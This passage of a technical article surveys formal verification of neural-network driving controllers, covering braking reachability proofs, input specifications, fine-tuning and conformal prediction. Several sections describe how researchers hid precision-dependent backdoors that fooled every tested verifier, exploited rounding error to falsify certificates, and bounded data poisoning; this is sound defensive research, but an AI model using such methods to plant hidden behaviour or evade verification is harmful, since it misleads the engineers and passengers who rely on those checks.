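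Each certificate applies only to a particular network on a particular road. Ghalan and colleagues trained another sixteen mixed-condition students for the arterial and gave them a stricter driving test. None passed, and every student that reached the fog test failed it. The team checked whether network size, image resolution or an unlucky training run explained why fog was harder to certify on the arterial, and concluded that the road itself was the cause.

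### Generated images

Blending requires two renderings of every view and covers only recorded positions. Another approach is to attach an image generator to the steering network, so that only the generator's few inputs vary. The competition benchmark with generated images of a vehicle ahead uses this approach.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) used α,β-CROWN to check five properties of two steering networks, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18. Their image generator produces 80 × 64 grey images from eight inputs, so the verifier works with eight inputs instead of 5,120 pixels. They grouped the generated images by steering direction. Two properties require the network to steer left on images in the "left" group and right on images in the "right" group. The other three require the steering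 value to stay within a given range, such as 0.1 to 0.4 for moderate right turns.

Both networks satisfied all five properties on undisturbed images, and each proof took less than a second. The team then trained generators on images with altered brightness or motion blur. NvidiaNet no longer stayed within the range for moderate right turns when brightness varied by up to 20% or blur extended over three or four pixels. ResNet18 satisfied all five properties with brightness changes of up to 40%, but at 50% it failed both the range for moderate right turns and the requirement to steer right on right-turn images.

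These proofs cover larger networks than the highway-driving student networks of Ghalan and colleagues, but only for images that the generator can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing a camera image with its generated version hardly changes the steering, and aim for a difference of about 1%. Engineers can measure this difference on a dataset, but that does not prove it will stay small for new images.

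Another weakness is that the formal definition puts an image in the "right" group if the controller itself steers right on it. An image of a left bend would join that group if the controller wrongly steered right, and the property could still hold. The property therefore tests whether the steering is consistent across similar images more than whether it suits the road.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) uses real dashcam videos to study two six-layer convolutional networks, one that detects objects and one that chooses the car's action. It tests whether small changes to an image could make the networks break safety and common-sense rules that they satisfied on the original. Because the rules refer to the networks' outputs, nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. But if the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image, a rule that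 depends on its output may never apply.

### Proofs over several seconds

The properties so far concern single images or an average over images. Proving that a car avoids a collision requires analyzing the closed loop, in which the network's output affects the next image it receives. Reachability analysis does this by computing, for each time step, a set that contains every state the car could be in. If none of these sets contains a collision, the car cannot collide during the steps computed. The analysis requires the image the camera would produce in each state, and no formula gives that image. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) therefore replaced the camera with an image generator so that existing reachability methods could be applied.

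*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) applies this approach to emergency braking. The car approaches a stationary vehicle, and a network sets the braking force from a camera image. The property to verify is that the car stops before it hits the vehicle. The generator and controller together have eight convolutional layers in one version and 22 convolutional layers plus two attention layers in another.

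The team divided all combinations of distance (up to 60 m) and speed (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 cells. For the simpler version, with 20 decisions per second, simulations found collisions starting from 3,463 cells. Of the rest, the verifier proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 undecided.

Many cells remained undecided because errors build up from step to step. After each calculation, the method rounds the result outwards to whole cells. A car that is almost stationary and nearly 60 m from the obstacle moves less than 2 cm in a twentieth of a second, but that may be enough to touch the next cell, which is 60 cm wide. The method then assumes that the car could be anywhere in that cell. When the team rounded after every step, the car's possible positions advanced one cell at a time until they reached the obstacle, so the verifier could not prove any cell safe. Rounding after every second step allowed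 it to prove 384 cells safe, and rounding after every third step raised that to 2,669. Rounding even less often was impractical because each extra step adds another copy of the generator and controller to the network under analysis.

Slowing the controller down made the proof easier but the braking slightly worse. At ten decisions per second instead of 20, only 7.4% of the cells remained undecided, and at five, only 3.5% did. The number of cells from which the car crashed rose by 1.7% and 4.4% respectively. The version with attention layers left 7.8% of cells undecided, so attention does not rule out a closed-loop proof when only a few numbers vary.

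The generator has four extra inputs that represent differences in the surroundings, such as weather or the appearance of the vehicle ahead. The analysis let these inputs vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. Wider ranges would cover more varied images but produce looser limits. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed such extra inputs in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so that each combination of distance and speed gives exactly one image. This makes the calculated sets much tighter, but it removes all variation in how a scene can look. Their braking controller takes a greyscale image of 96 × 96 pixels and has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with about 37,000 parameters.

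The proof covers 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The car starts 6 to 8 m from a stationary vehicle at 6 to 6.4 m/s, and two numbers that describe its brakes also vary. The car must never hit the vehicle and must end up no more than 3.5 m away. The verifier repeatedly splits this set of starting conditions and tries to show that each piece satisfies or violates the property. After 800 seconds, the best of the eight splitting strategies compared had left 55.55% of the set undecided. A longer run might settle more of it, but the problem is already small, with a two-second manoeuvre, four varying numbers and a very small network.

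In the braking example, Geng and colleagues found that the camera images and the controller caused more of the looseness than the car's motion did, 78% on average. A wide starting set allows a wide range of possible images, which gives loose limits on the braking command at every step.

Geng and colleagues also compared driving with generated images to driving with simulator images. In the braking example, the two paths differed by about 4.5% of the range of each variable. The proof does not account for this difference, so a certificate with a small margin might not hold with the original camera. Closing the gap would require bounding the difference for every relevant state, and they leave even a statistical bound to future work.

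In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) avoid learned image generators because these may miss images the camera could produce. Instead, they split a scene into objects, describe how each one shifts or rotates as the system moves, and calculate bounds for every pixel. The bounds are sound if the descriptions are right. They showed that this works for systems like a pole on a cart or a swinging arm. A street would need a similar description of every vehicle, pedestrian, shadow and reflection that might appear.

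### Full-scale planners

The steering and braking networks are far simpler than a modern end-to-end stack. Alpamayo, for example, has roughly 300,000 times as many parameters as the braking controller of Geng and colleagues. Nobody appears to have published a formal safety proof for a planner such as UniAD or for a vision-language-action model, which combines images, language and motion.

Guan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a broad survey of work published up to June 2026. They write that formal verification of high-dimensional driving policies "remains much less developed than empirical benchmarking". Most of the public work they reviewed reports better benchmark scores, not guarantees. They also note that reachability analysis is difficult to scale to systems that depend on perception and interact with many road users. Their survey leaves out proprietary systems whose developers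 have published too little technical detail, so it cannot show what companies have verified privately.

Most newer planners output a path instead of a steering command. This makes the required output easier to specify, because engineers can check a path against lane boundaries, speed limits and the positions of other vehicles. The inputs are still hard to specify, because the specification has to describe scenes in terms of pixels.

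Benchmarks do not provide a ready-made specification either. Many compare the planned path with the one a human driver took. Guan and colleagues point out that the recorded path is only one of several a driver might reasonably have chosen, and that after a small deviation from it, the rest of the path can become unsuitable. A planner proved to always stay close to recorded paths could therefore still make poor decisions, and a planner that makes good decisions could fail to meet that requirement.

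The word "verifiable" appears in work on large driving models, but with a different meaning. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents models with 2 and 4 billion parameters that output both a path and a short phrase describing the car's intended motion. Rules translate the path into the same vocabulary and check whether it matches the phrase. This can catch a mismatch in the output being checked, but it guarantees nothing about the outputs for other images. A dangerous manoeuvre would also pass the check if the phrase matched the path.

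## What must a proof assume about the road, the task and the computer?

Every proof about a driving network starts from assumptions that the proof cannot establish. Some describe the images a camera can deliver, some define a correct output, and some concern the arithmetic of the computer that runs the network. If any of these assumptions is false, the car can be unsafe even though every step of the proof is correct.

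### Which images can the camera deliver?

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) reports that neural network verification has progressed rapidly but is still limited to local robustness. Researchers use the term "ball" for the set of images in which every pixel is within ε of its original value. Balls are easy to specify and work well with bound propagation, but they poorly describe how an image changes at nightfall.

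Suppose that on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a lane marking has a brightness of 0.7 and the asphalt around it 0.4. If night darkens the marking to 0.3, a ball around the daytime image needs a radius of at least 0.4 to contain the night image. That is about 50 times the radius of 2/255 at which verifiers already leave some problems undecided. The same ball contains an image in which the marking has vanished because both surfaces have a brightness of 0.55, and another in which the marking has moved a metre to the side. A good network should steer differently when the marking has moved, so the claim that its steering hardly changes across the ball is false, and even a faster verifier could not prove it.

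One alternative is to let only a few meaningful quantities vary and calculate every pixel from them. The proof then depends on the formula used, which can look right and still be misleading, as Ghalan and colleagues found with fog. Formulas work best where geometry determines the image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives limits on every pixel for a camera that moves in three dimensions, without a simulator or a learned image generator, and applies them to a network that recognises runways. A homography describes how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves, so it suits a nearly flat runway but not a street with parked vans and pedestrians.

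Nobody has a simple formula for how snow changes an image, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) learn the disturbance from data in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They train a generator G that takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z and returns an altered image. In simplified notation, the input set is every image G(x, z) for which the norm of z is at most δ. As in the steering proofs with generated images, the verifier varies only z. The team tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs, with disturbances such as blur, brightness and fog.

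Earlier work had shown that, if training goes well, such a generator can closely approximate real disturbances. For a real pair of clean and disturbed images, there is with high probability a short z that generates an image within a small distance β of the disturbed one. This result doesn't cover every image, and the classifier might still give a different answer for a real image at distance β from a generated one. Adding a ball of radius β around each generated image would cover that distance but make the proof harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They add that a counterexample is useful either way, because a person can inspect it to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

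*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* gives guarantees for an aircraft that must stay on the runway while taxiing, but describes them as "only as strong as the expressiveness of the generative model". It proposes measuring how much of the range of plausible images the generator covers. Cai and colleagues explain that the researchers also shrank colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey images of 8 × 16, which reduced each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They then replaced the generator with a smaller network that imitates it, so the proof applies to the smaller network's images rather than the camera's.

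Researchers can at least measure the mismatch. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) runs the same perception network on generated images and on images held out from the generator's training, then compares the network's estimates of position or distance. This is a better test than visual similarity because the car acts on the estimates. But the comparison shows only the median and the middle half of the estimates, and a collision may well come from a rare image whose estimate falls outside that range. The paper still describes emergency braking as an open benchmark.

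A third approach is to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and calculate what a camera would see. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) do this in *Abstract Rendering* for scenes made of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that software fits to photographs. To draw a pixel, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours, with nearer blobs hiding those behind them. Li and colleagues carry a whole range of camera positions through these steps to calculate lower and upper limits for the colour of every pixel.

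The blending step was the hardest because a moving camera can change which blob is in front. If the calculation merges all the possible orders, several blobs of different colours may each count as the front one, and the upper limit can turn white. The team replaced the sorting with a formula that checks which blob in each pair hides the other. Their method handles scenes of more than 750,000 blobs and covers both camera rotation and sideways movement.

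If the result records only an interval for each pixel, it again includes combinations of pixel values that no camera could produce, although far fewer than a ball large enough to cover the same movement. More seriously, the proof assumes that the model of the scene is complete and that the renderer matches the camera. A model built from photographs of one street contains only what was there when they were taken, and the rendering formula has no term for dirt on the lens or the glare of headlights. Engineers can add missing objects and effects only if they think of them.

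### What counts as a correct output?

Rendering also helps define correct behaviour. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues suggest stating robustness in terms of scenes instead of pixels. If s and s′ are similar scenes and R is the renderer, the network's outputs for R(s) and R(s′) should be similar too. The description s can list where every pedestrian stands, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. The emergency-braking proofs use this kind of description, since their image generator takes the distance to the vehicle ahead as an input. But the definition applies only to images made from a known scene, and the network has to work out the scene when the image comes from a real camera.

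Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. They recommend specifying the whole vehicle instead. For an automatic braking system, they write

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ].

G means "at all times", so the formula requires that whenever the automated vehicle is moving, its distance from objects around it exceeds Δ.

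This formula is precise, but it is not a usable definition of safe driving. A car that never moves satisfies it, while a car creeping forward in a queue violates it when a cyclist squeezes past, even though the car has done nothing wrong. If other road users may do anything, no moving car can guarantee that it will satisfy the formula, because someone could always drive into it. The specification also needs assumptions about other people's behaviour, which formal rules for safe distance are meant to supply.

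Turning a requirement on the vehicle into one on the network is also difficult. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from a specification of the whole system, but they say these constraints only guide the search for counterexamples and do not specify the network itself. Deciding which errors a specification must forbid requires an analysis of the whole vehicle, because a misread road sign on an empty side street may not matter, while a slightly wrong distance at high speed can cause a crash.

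Traffic law does not define correct driving precisely enough for a proof. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022), written at Five, a British company that developed self-driving software, describes the problem. Traffic rules were written for people. They have exceptions and sometimes conflict, and some are open-ended, such as Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in".

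A specification would have to define "cut in" with a number. Suppose a car at 29 m/s overtakes a lorry at 25 m/s. If the car must leave the lorry a one-second gap, it can move back about 6 seconds after passing, but a two-second gap would take more than 12 seconds. Either choice is defensible, and in dense traffic the longer gap might never open up. Under another rule, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Checking this would require knowing whether the other driver would have slowed down anyway.

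Some rules do translate well into signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time, and Hawasly and colleagues give these to a planner as constraints. They also report on GRIT, which predicts other vehicles' goals with learned decision trees. A solver can check stated properties of these trees, and in four urban settings GRIT was about as accurate as deep-learning methods. However, a vehicle's goal is a simpler output than six complete paths.

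*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network as the missing definition. A specification could require the driving network to slow the car whenever the second network detects a stop sign. Companies might share such reference networks, and regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV might provide them. A proof would then show that the two networks agree. As with the rules for dashcam videos, the specification doesn't apply when the reference network misses something. The reference network would probably also detect stop signs in many meaningless pixel patterns, and each could produce a counterexample that no driver will ever see.

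Engineers may not need a complete definition, because partial properties are worth proving. Seshia and colleagues list many that people can write down. For example, a car detector should give the same answer when the car appears elsewhere in the image. Another property is monotonicity, which for driving might mean that the braking force never falls as an obstacle gets closer.

This reply is partly right. Such properties can be stated without defining a pedestrian, and a counterexample to one of them often reveals a real defect. For small networks whose inputs are distances and speeds, they can cover much of what engineers care about. But a network can satisfy a list of partial properties and still be unsafe. For example, a network that always brakes at full force passes the braking test above.

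Many partial properties also require someone to specify the input set. One definition of global robustness that Seshia and colleagues give requires that no small change to any input alter the answer. Every classifier that distinguishes between two classes must violate this, because the answer has to change somewhere between an image of a lorry and an image of an empty road. The property becomes reasonable only if it is restricted to images that clearly show one or the other, and someone must again specify which images those are.

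### Does the car compute what the verifier analysed?

Engineers have more control over the premises about the computer, because they choose it. The usual proofs treat weights and sums as exact real numbers, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Working from left to right, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ gives 2, while 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0.

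The same network can return slightly different outputs for the same image. It may add up thousands of products for a single unit, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and how many images the computer processes together. *TAO* (2025) lists this order, the merging of several operations into one and the scheduling of work on the chip as reasons why deployed software gives varying results.

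In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its limits contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding their own limits outwards, but the small sum above shows that this does not guarantee practical soundness. A verifier that adds the numbers in the first order makes no rounding error and concludes that the result is exactly 2, while a car that uses the second order gets 0. The team proves that no limits from interval arithmetic are safe in general unless the verifier follows a suitable order, and suspects that finding such an order is NP-hard.

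To show that this matters, they hid sums of this kind in a network that recognises handwritten digits. These sums give different results in different computing environments, and in some environments the result activates a hidden part of the network that makes its answers wrong. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another classified 0.11% correctly when a GPU processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

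The team then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on these networks and the first 100 test images. The verifiers included β-CROWN, which is part of the competition's winning tool. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour that depends on precision. Of the three versions that depend on the order of addition, every verifier caught the easiest and missed the hardest. Four caught the middle one, which the team attributes to luck.

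The network in the hardest version misbehaved in none of the eight environments the team tried, so its certificates were false only for orders of addition that a computer might use. The team argues that verifiers should cover those orders anyway, because engineers can rarely list every order that a complex system allows. The precision failures are harder to dispute, because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common.

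A verifier can falsely certify an ordinary trained network that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened an image until a complete verifier could only just prove the network robust for it. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer, and made tiny random adjustments until rounding error changed the network's answer. They repeated this for several ways of computing a convolution on processors and graphics cards, and each had its own counterexamples because each rounds differently. The attack works only with images chosen to lie at the very edge of what the verifier can prove.

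Rounding also complicates the judging of the annual verification competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification within a small tolerance, but a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem. Suppose a specification covers inputs up to 1 and the property fails only above 1.00001. The property is true for all the inputs covered, yet a "counterexample" at 1.00002 could also have counted as correct.

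*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a stricter rule. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't treat the counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof. This explains the contradictory verdicts on the cruise-control benchmark. The organisers admit that the rule is a compromise, because their reference run also uses rounded arithmetic.

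### How much does rounding matter for an honest network?

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether the attack is merely a curiosity, given that nobody trains a network to contain sums like those by accident. The certifier it tests uses exact arithmetic. It calculates the greatest rate at which a network's scores can change with the input, and certifies an image if the leading score is far enough ahead.

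For three naturally trained image classifiers, Murray's search found false certificates only for changes of about 0.000002 or less, far too small to matter, and none at the sizes people normally test. The certificates usually had some slack, and the rounding errors were tiny in comparison.

The outcome changed when Murray tampered with the weights so that a network added a huge constant and subtracted it again later. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but the large intermediate values magnify the rounding errors about a millionfold. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted change that altered the answer, so the certificates were false. For the classifier of small colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

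Rounding is a small problem for a network that a carmaker has trained itself and whose certificates hold by some margin. It is a larger problem if the carmaker buys the network or builds on weights from elsewhere, because someone may have tampered with the network to exploit rounding errors, and neither its accuracy nor a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic would reveal this. Adding a safety margin helps only if someone has calculated how large the rounding errors can get.

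Murray's own certifier does that calculation. It bounds how far rounding can shift the outputs for any input in the set, whatever order the computer uses for its sums, and requires the lead to be larger by that amount. It takes milliseconds per image and loses relatively few certificates, except on the colour photographs. This partly addresses the finding that no tested verifier was practically sound. However, the certifier covers plain layered networks with functions such as ReLU, not the exponentials in attention. Murray's theorems have computer-checked proofs, but there is no such proof that the program applies them correctly.

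The method also depends on numerical precision. In a sum of n products, rounding can cause a relative error of up to (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻¹¹ for 16-bit ones. With 4,096 products, this limit is about 0.02% at 32 bits and 640% at 16 bits. Murray found certification infeasible with 16-bit numbers even for small networks. Engineers often use 16-bit formats to save memory in large models, which are already the hardest to verify for other reasons, so these models are also likely to have the loosest bounds on rounding error.

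Integer arithmetic would remove part of the difficulty. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which store weights and intermediate values as small integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the totals stay within range. *No Soundness in the Real World* also describes fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a route to practical soundness. But the proof must then be about the quantised network, and the verifier must account for every step at which the network rounds its values.

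A carmaker could also keep the computer's hardware and software fixed. Bound propagation is practically sound if it uses exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed program. This is more realistic in a car than in a data centre, because the manufacturer chooses the chip and the software, and the car can process one image at a time. It makes the program somewhat slower and takes some engineering effort, as *TAO* notes of reproducible software in general. An update to a software library could then require a new certificate even if the network's weights have not changed.

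## What does dependence on data do to a proof?

Ullrich and colleagues expect no formal proofs for complex driving systems, partly because the behaviour of these systems depends on data. They consider the training data, the data received on the road and any difference between the two, each of which affects a proof differently.

### Frozen weights and fine-tuning

A proof about a trained network starts from its weights, so it makes no difference which data produced them. The earlier example,

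f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1, whether the weights came from a million hours of driving or from a textbook.

The proof no longer applies when the weights change. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the first ReLU term by 1.3. The output at (1, 1) is now 2.6, so the property is false. With a factor of 1.2, the maximum is 2.4 and the property still holds, but the old proof doesn't show this because it is about a different function.

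Ullrich and colleagues are therefore right that a fine-tuned product needs a new proof. If engineers freeze the general-purpose "backbone" network and train only a few new layers on top, any limits they proved for the backbone's output remain valid, but they still have to verify the new layers. The more of the old work they can reuse, the less serious the problem is.

### Reusing an earlier proof

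The original proof for f split the inputs into three cases, according to the signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. For the version with a factor of 1.2, the same three cases give limits of 2, 2.4 and 2.4. A verifier that stores the cases can skip the search for useful splits and recompute only the three limits.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a verifier built on this idea. IVAN stores the tree of splits from the old proof, removes the splits that hardly tightened the limits, and starts verifying the new network from the remaining tree. It recomputes the limits with the new weights and splits further where necessary, so it stays sound and complete. In the best case, the tree shrank from 345 nodes to 28, and verification took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5.

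The team tested IVAN after rounding the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, and after changing every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a verifier that started from scratch. Values below 1 mean IVAN was slower.

| Network | ReLU units | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
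| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, basic | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

For the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 units each, IVAN was 9.5 times faster after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times faster after 8-bit rounding. After random changes of 10%, the old tree hindered verification for four of the five image classifiers. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes the same pattern for another kind of verifier, which can reuse many results after a small change but may have to search more than usual after a large one.

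Ugare and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. They argue that a random change of 2% in every weight alters a network more than rounding or fine-tuning does in practice, but engineers who fine-tune a predictor for a new city want its behaviour to change. The largest network in the table is also smaller than the larger of the two highway steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified. Above all, reuse requires an earlier proof. A threefold speedup helps a carmaker that has verified its network once and wants to verify it again after each update, but it doesn't help much if the first proof was infeasible.

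A later tool, Olive, starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Olive on 1,445 problems from 15 pruned or rounded networks. It clearly outperformed IVAN where the property was false, but only matched it where the property was true. An older method, proof transfer, reuses intermediate limits instead of splits. According to Ugare and colleagues, it works only with incomplete verifiers and certain kinds of disturbance, such as changes to one patch of an image.

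### How far may the weights move?

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the old proof may still apply without new verification. Let δ be the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) and η the largest size, measured the same way, of the last layer's input vector. The output then changes by at most δη, so the property still holds if the old proof left a margin of at least that much.

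For f, the proved limit was 2 and the specification allowed 2.5, so the margin is 0.5. Since η is 2, any change of up to 0.5/2 = 0.25 is safe. Multiplying one weight by 1.2 changes it by 0.2, which is within that range. Multiplying it by 1.3 changes it by 0.3, which is more than 0.25, and in this case the property does fail. Ugare and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for the last layer and leave changes to the other layers for future work.

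Differential verification compares two complete networks. *Revisiting Differential Verification* uses it to prove that a pruned and retrained network behaves like the validated original. If their outputs never differ by more than the margin in the original's certificate, that certificate carries over to the new network. This suits pruning, which aims to keep the same behaviour in a smaller network, but when engineers fine-tune a network to correct a fault, the outputs have to differ where the fault was.

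In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues do the verification before the update. They use interval bound propagation, with the weights as the unknowns, to calculate a region of weights in which a property is certain to hold. They then force every update to stay inside that region. For f, the output cannot exceed 2.5 as long as neither term has a factor above 1.25, so an update that would raise a factor to 1.3 raises it only to 1.25. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the engineers use.

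This works best when few layers change. The team updated every layer of a digit classifier, which had two small convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. For ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, they updated only the last layer, and for language models only a single layer added on top. In deeper networks, loose intervals can leave the early layers practically frozen.

A certified region can also be too restrictive for a network to learn a new task. In one experiment with digits, a network confined to such a region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. This rose to 73% on average when the team used sample data from the second task to decide which weights to leave free. Carmakers usually know what they want to improve, so they could do the same.

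The property that the team protects is average accuracy on the earlier task, which they estimate from N held-out examples. To allow for an unlucky sample, they subtract

√(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.001, this costs 5.9 percentage points. The result is a statistical guarantee about typical inputs, not a proof for every input in a set.

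If a supplier does the fine-tuning, the carmaker may not be allowed to see the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to prove, without revealing either model's weights, that a model differs from an approved one only in permitted ways, such as by a limited total amount. A small change can still be dangerous, so the carmaker would also need to know that every permitted change is safe.

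### Tampering with the training data

Training data come from many sources, and an attacker may alter some of the data. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate how far such tampering can move the weights. They keep a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each training step, they work out the smallest and largest updates the attacker could cause and move the limits accordingly. After training, a verifier checks the property for all weights between the limits.

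These limits can quickly become too wide. For example, a model might have a single weight w, which starts at 0 and should reach 1. Each training step moves w halfway towards the average label in a batch of 100, and an attacker may alter five of the labels by up to 0.1. The average label then stays between 0.995 and 1.005, so the attacker can never shift w by more than 0.005. But the method calculates the lower limit by combining the lowest possible weight with the update for the highest, and the upper limit by doing the reverse, so the gap between the limits grows by more than half at every step. After 20 steps, the limits are about 16.6 above and below the correct value.

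Engineers therefore often have to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get useful limits. Exact limits would have no slack, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) pursues them, but Sosnin and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard to compute exact limits on even a single example's contribution to an update.

Their largest test used PilotNet, the early steering network. They trained it on five driving videos, then kept its convolutional layers fixed and fine-tuned its fully connected layers, with 100, 50 and 10 units, on a video with difficult lighting. The method gave limits on the steering error for different numbers of altered labels, including a case where an attacker could change 300 labels in every batch by up to 0.01. These limits loosened as the alterations grew in number or size. The calculation increased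 the training time per step from 42 to 53 seconds.

In another test, the team used batches of 6,000 retinal scans to fine-tune the last layers of a small network that detects disease. They could guarantee that the fine-tuned network would stay more accurate than the original as long as fewer than about 600 labels per batch were wrong. The guarantee covers careless labelling as well as deliberate tampering.

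### Attention and memory during a drive

A transformer's attention and a recurrent network's memory cells depend on runtime data, while the weights stay fixed. Attention scores are intermediate results that the network computes from its input, just like the outputs of ReLU units. A proof for every input in a set therefore covers every attention pattern those inputs can produce. However, attention multiplies intermediate results together, which makes the proof's bounds looser.

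Memory requires more care. If a predictor reads the last five seconds afresh each time, the history is simply part of the input. If it keeps a running memory, the proof must also cover every memory state that can arise. A common design, the long short-term memory cell, updates a stored value c to

c′ = φc + ιg.

The network computes all three multipliers from the incoming data and its previous output, with φ and ι between 0 and 1 and g between −1 and 1. These bounds alone would allow c to grow by almost 1 at every step. But if a verifier can show that φ never exceeds 0.9, then a c that starts between −10 and 10 stays in that range, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. This is an invariant like those in the seL4 proof, and it holds for a drive of any length.

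If a car updated its weights while driving, each update would be a small fine-tuning, and the certificate would no longer hold unless the new weights stayed inside a certified region.

### Will the road resemble the training data?

Suppose two cars run the same network, one in Arizona and the other in northern Norway. Any calculation from the weights gives the same result for both, but only the car in Norway encounters snow-covered lane markings for months every year. How often a car encounters such scenes depends on the road, and engineers can establish it only by observation. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

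A formal proof that covers every image in a set holds for those images in both countries, regardless of how often they appear in each. Shift still matters because engineers have to choose the set, and they often build it from recordings or from image generators trained on recordings. If none of those recordings contain snow, the proof probably won't cover snow.

Ullrich and colleagues conclude that safety assurance must be based on data whichever approach engineers choose. This conclusion is too strong for a network like ACAS Xu, whose five inputs have ranges that engineers can write down. It is much more convincing for camera images, where the input set usually comes from data, and for any claim about how often a car will fail.

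### Guarantees calculated from past errors

Conformal prediction makes the role of data explicit. It uses past forecast errors to draw a region that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. Engineers first choose an acceptable failure probability δ. They then collect n errors on examples that they did not use for training, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the error q at position

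⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error will be at most q with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

Suppose a predictor has forecast the positions of nine vehicles three seconds ahead and missed by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.9 metres. With δ = 0.2, the position in this ranking is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest error, 1.6 m. The next forecast's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. A circle of radius 1.6 m around that forecast will therefore contain the vehicle with a probability of at least 80%. The argument works for a predictor of any size or design.

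The 80% is an average over all situations and all possible sets of past errors. Coverage could be 95% on motorways and 40% at junctions.

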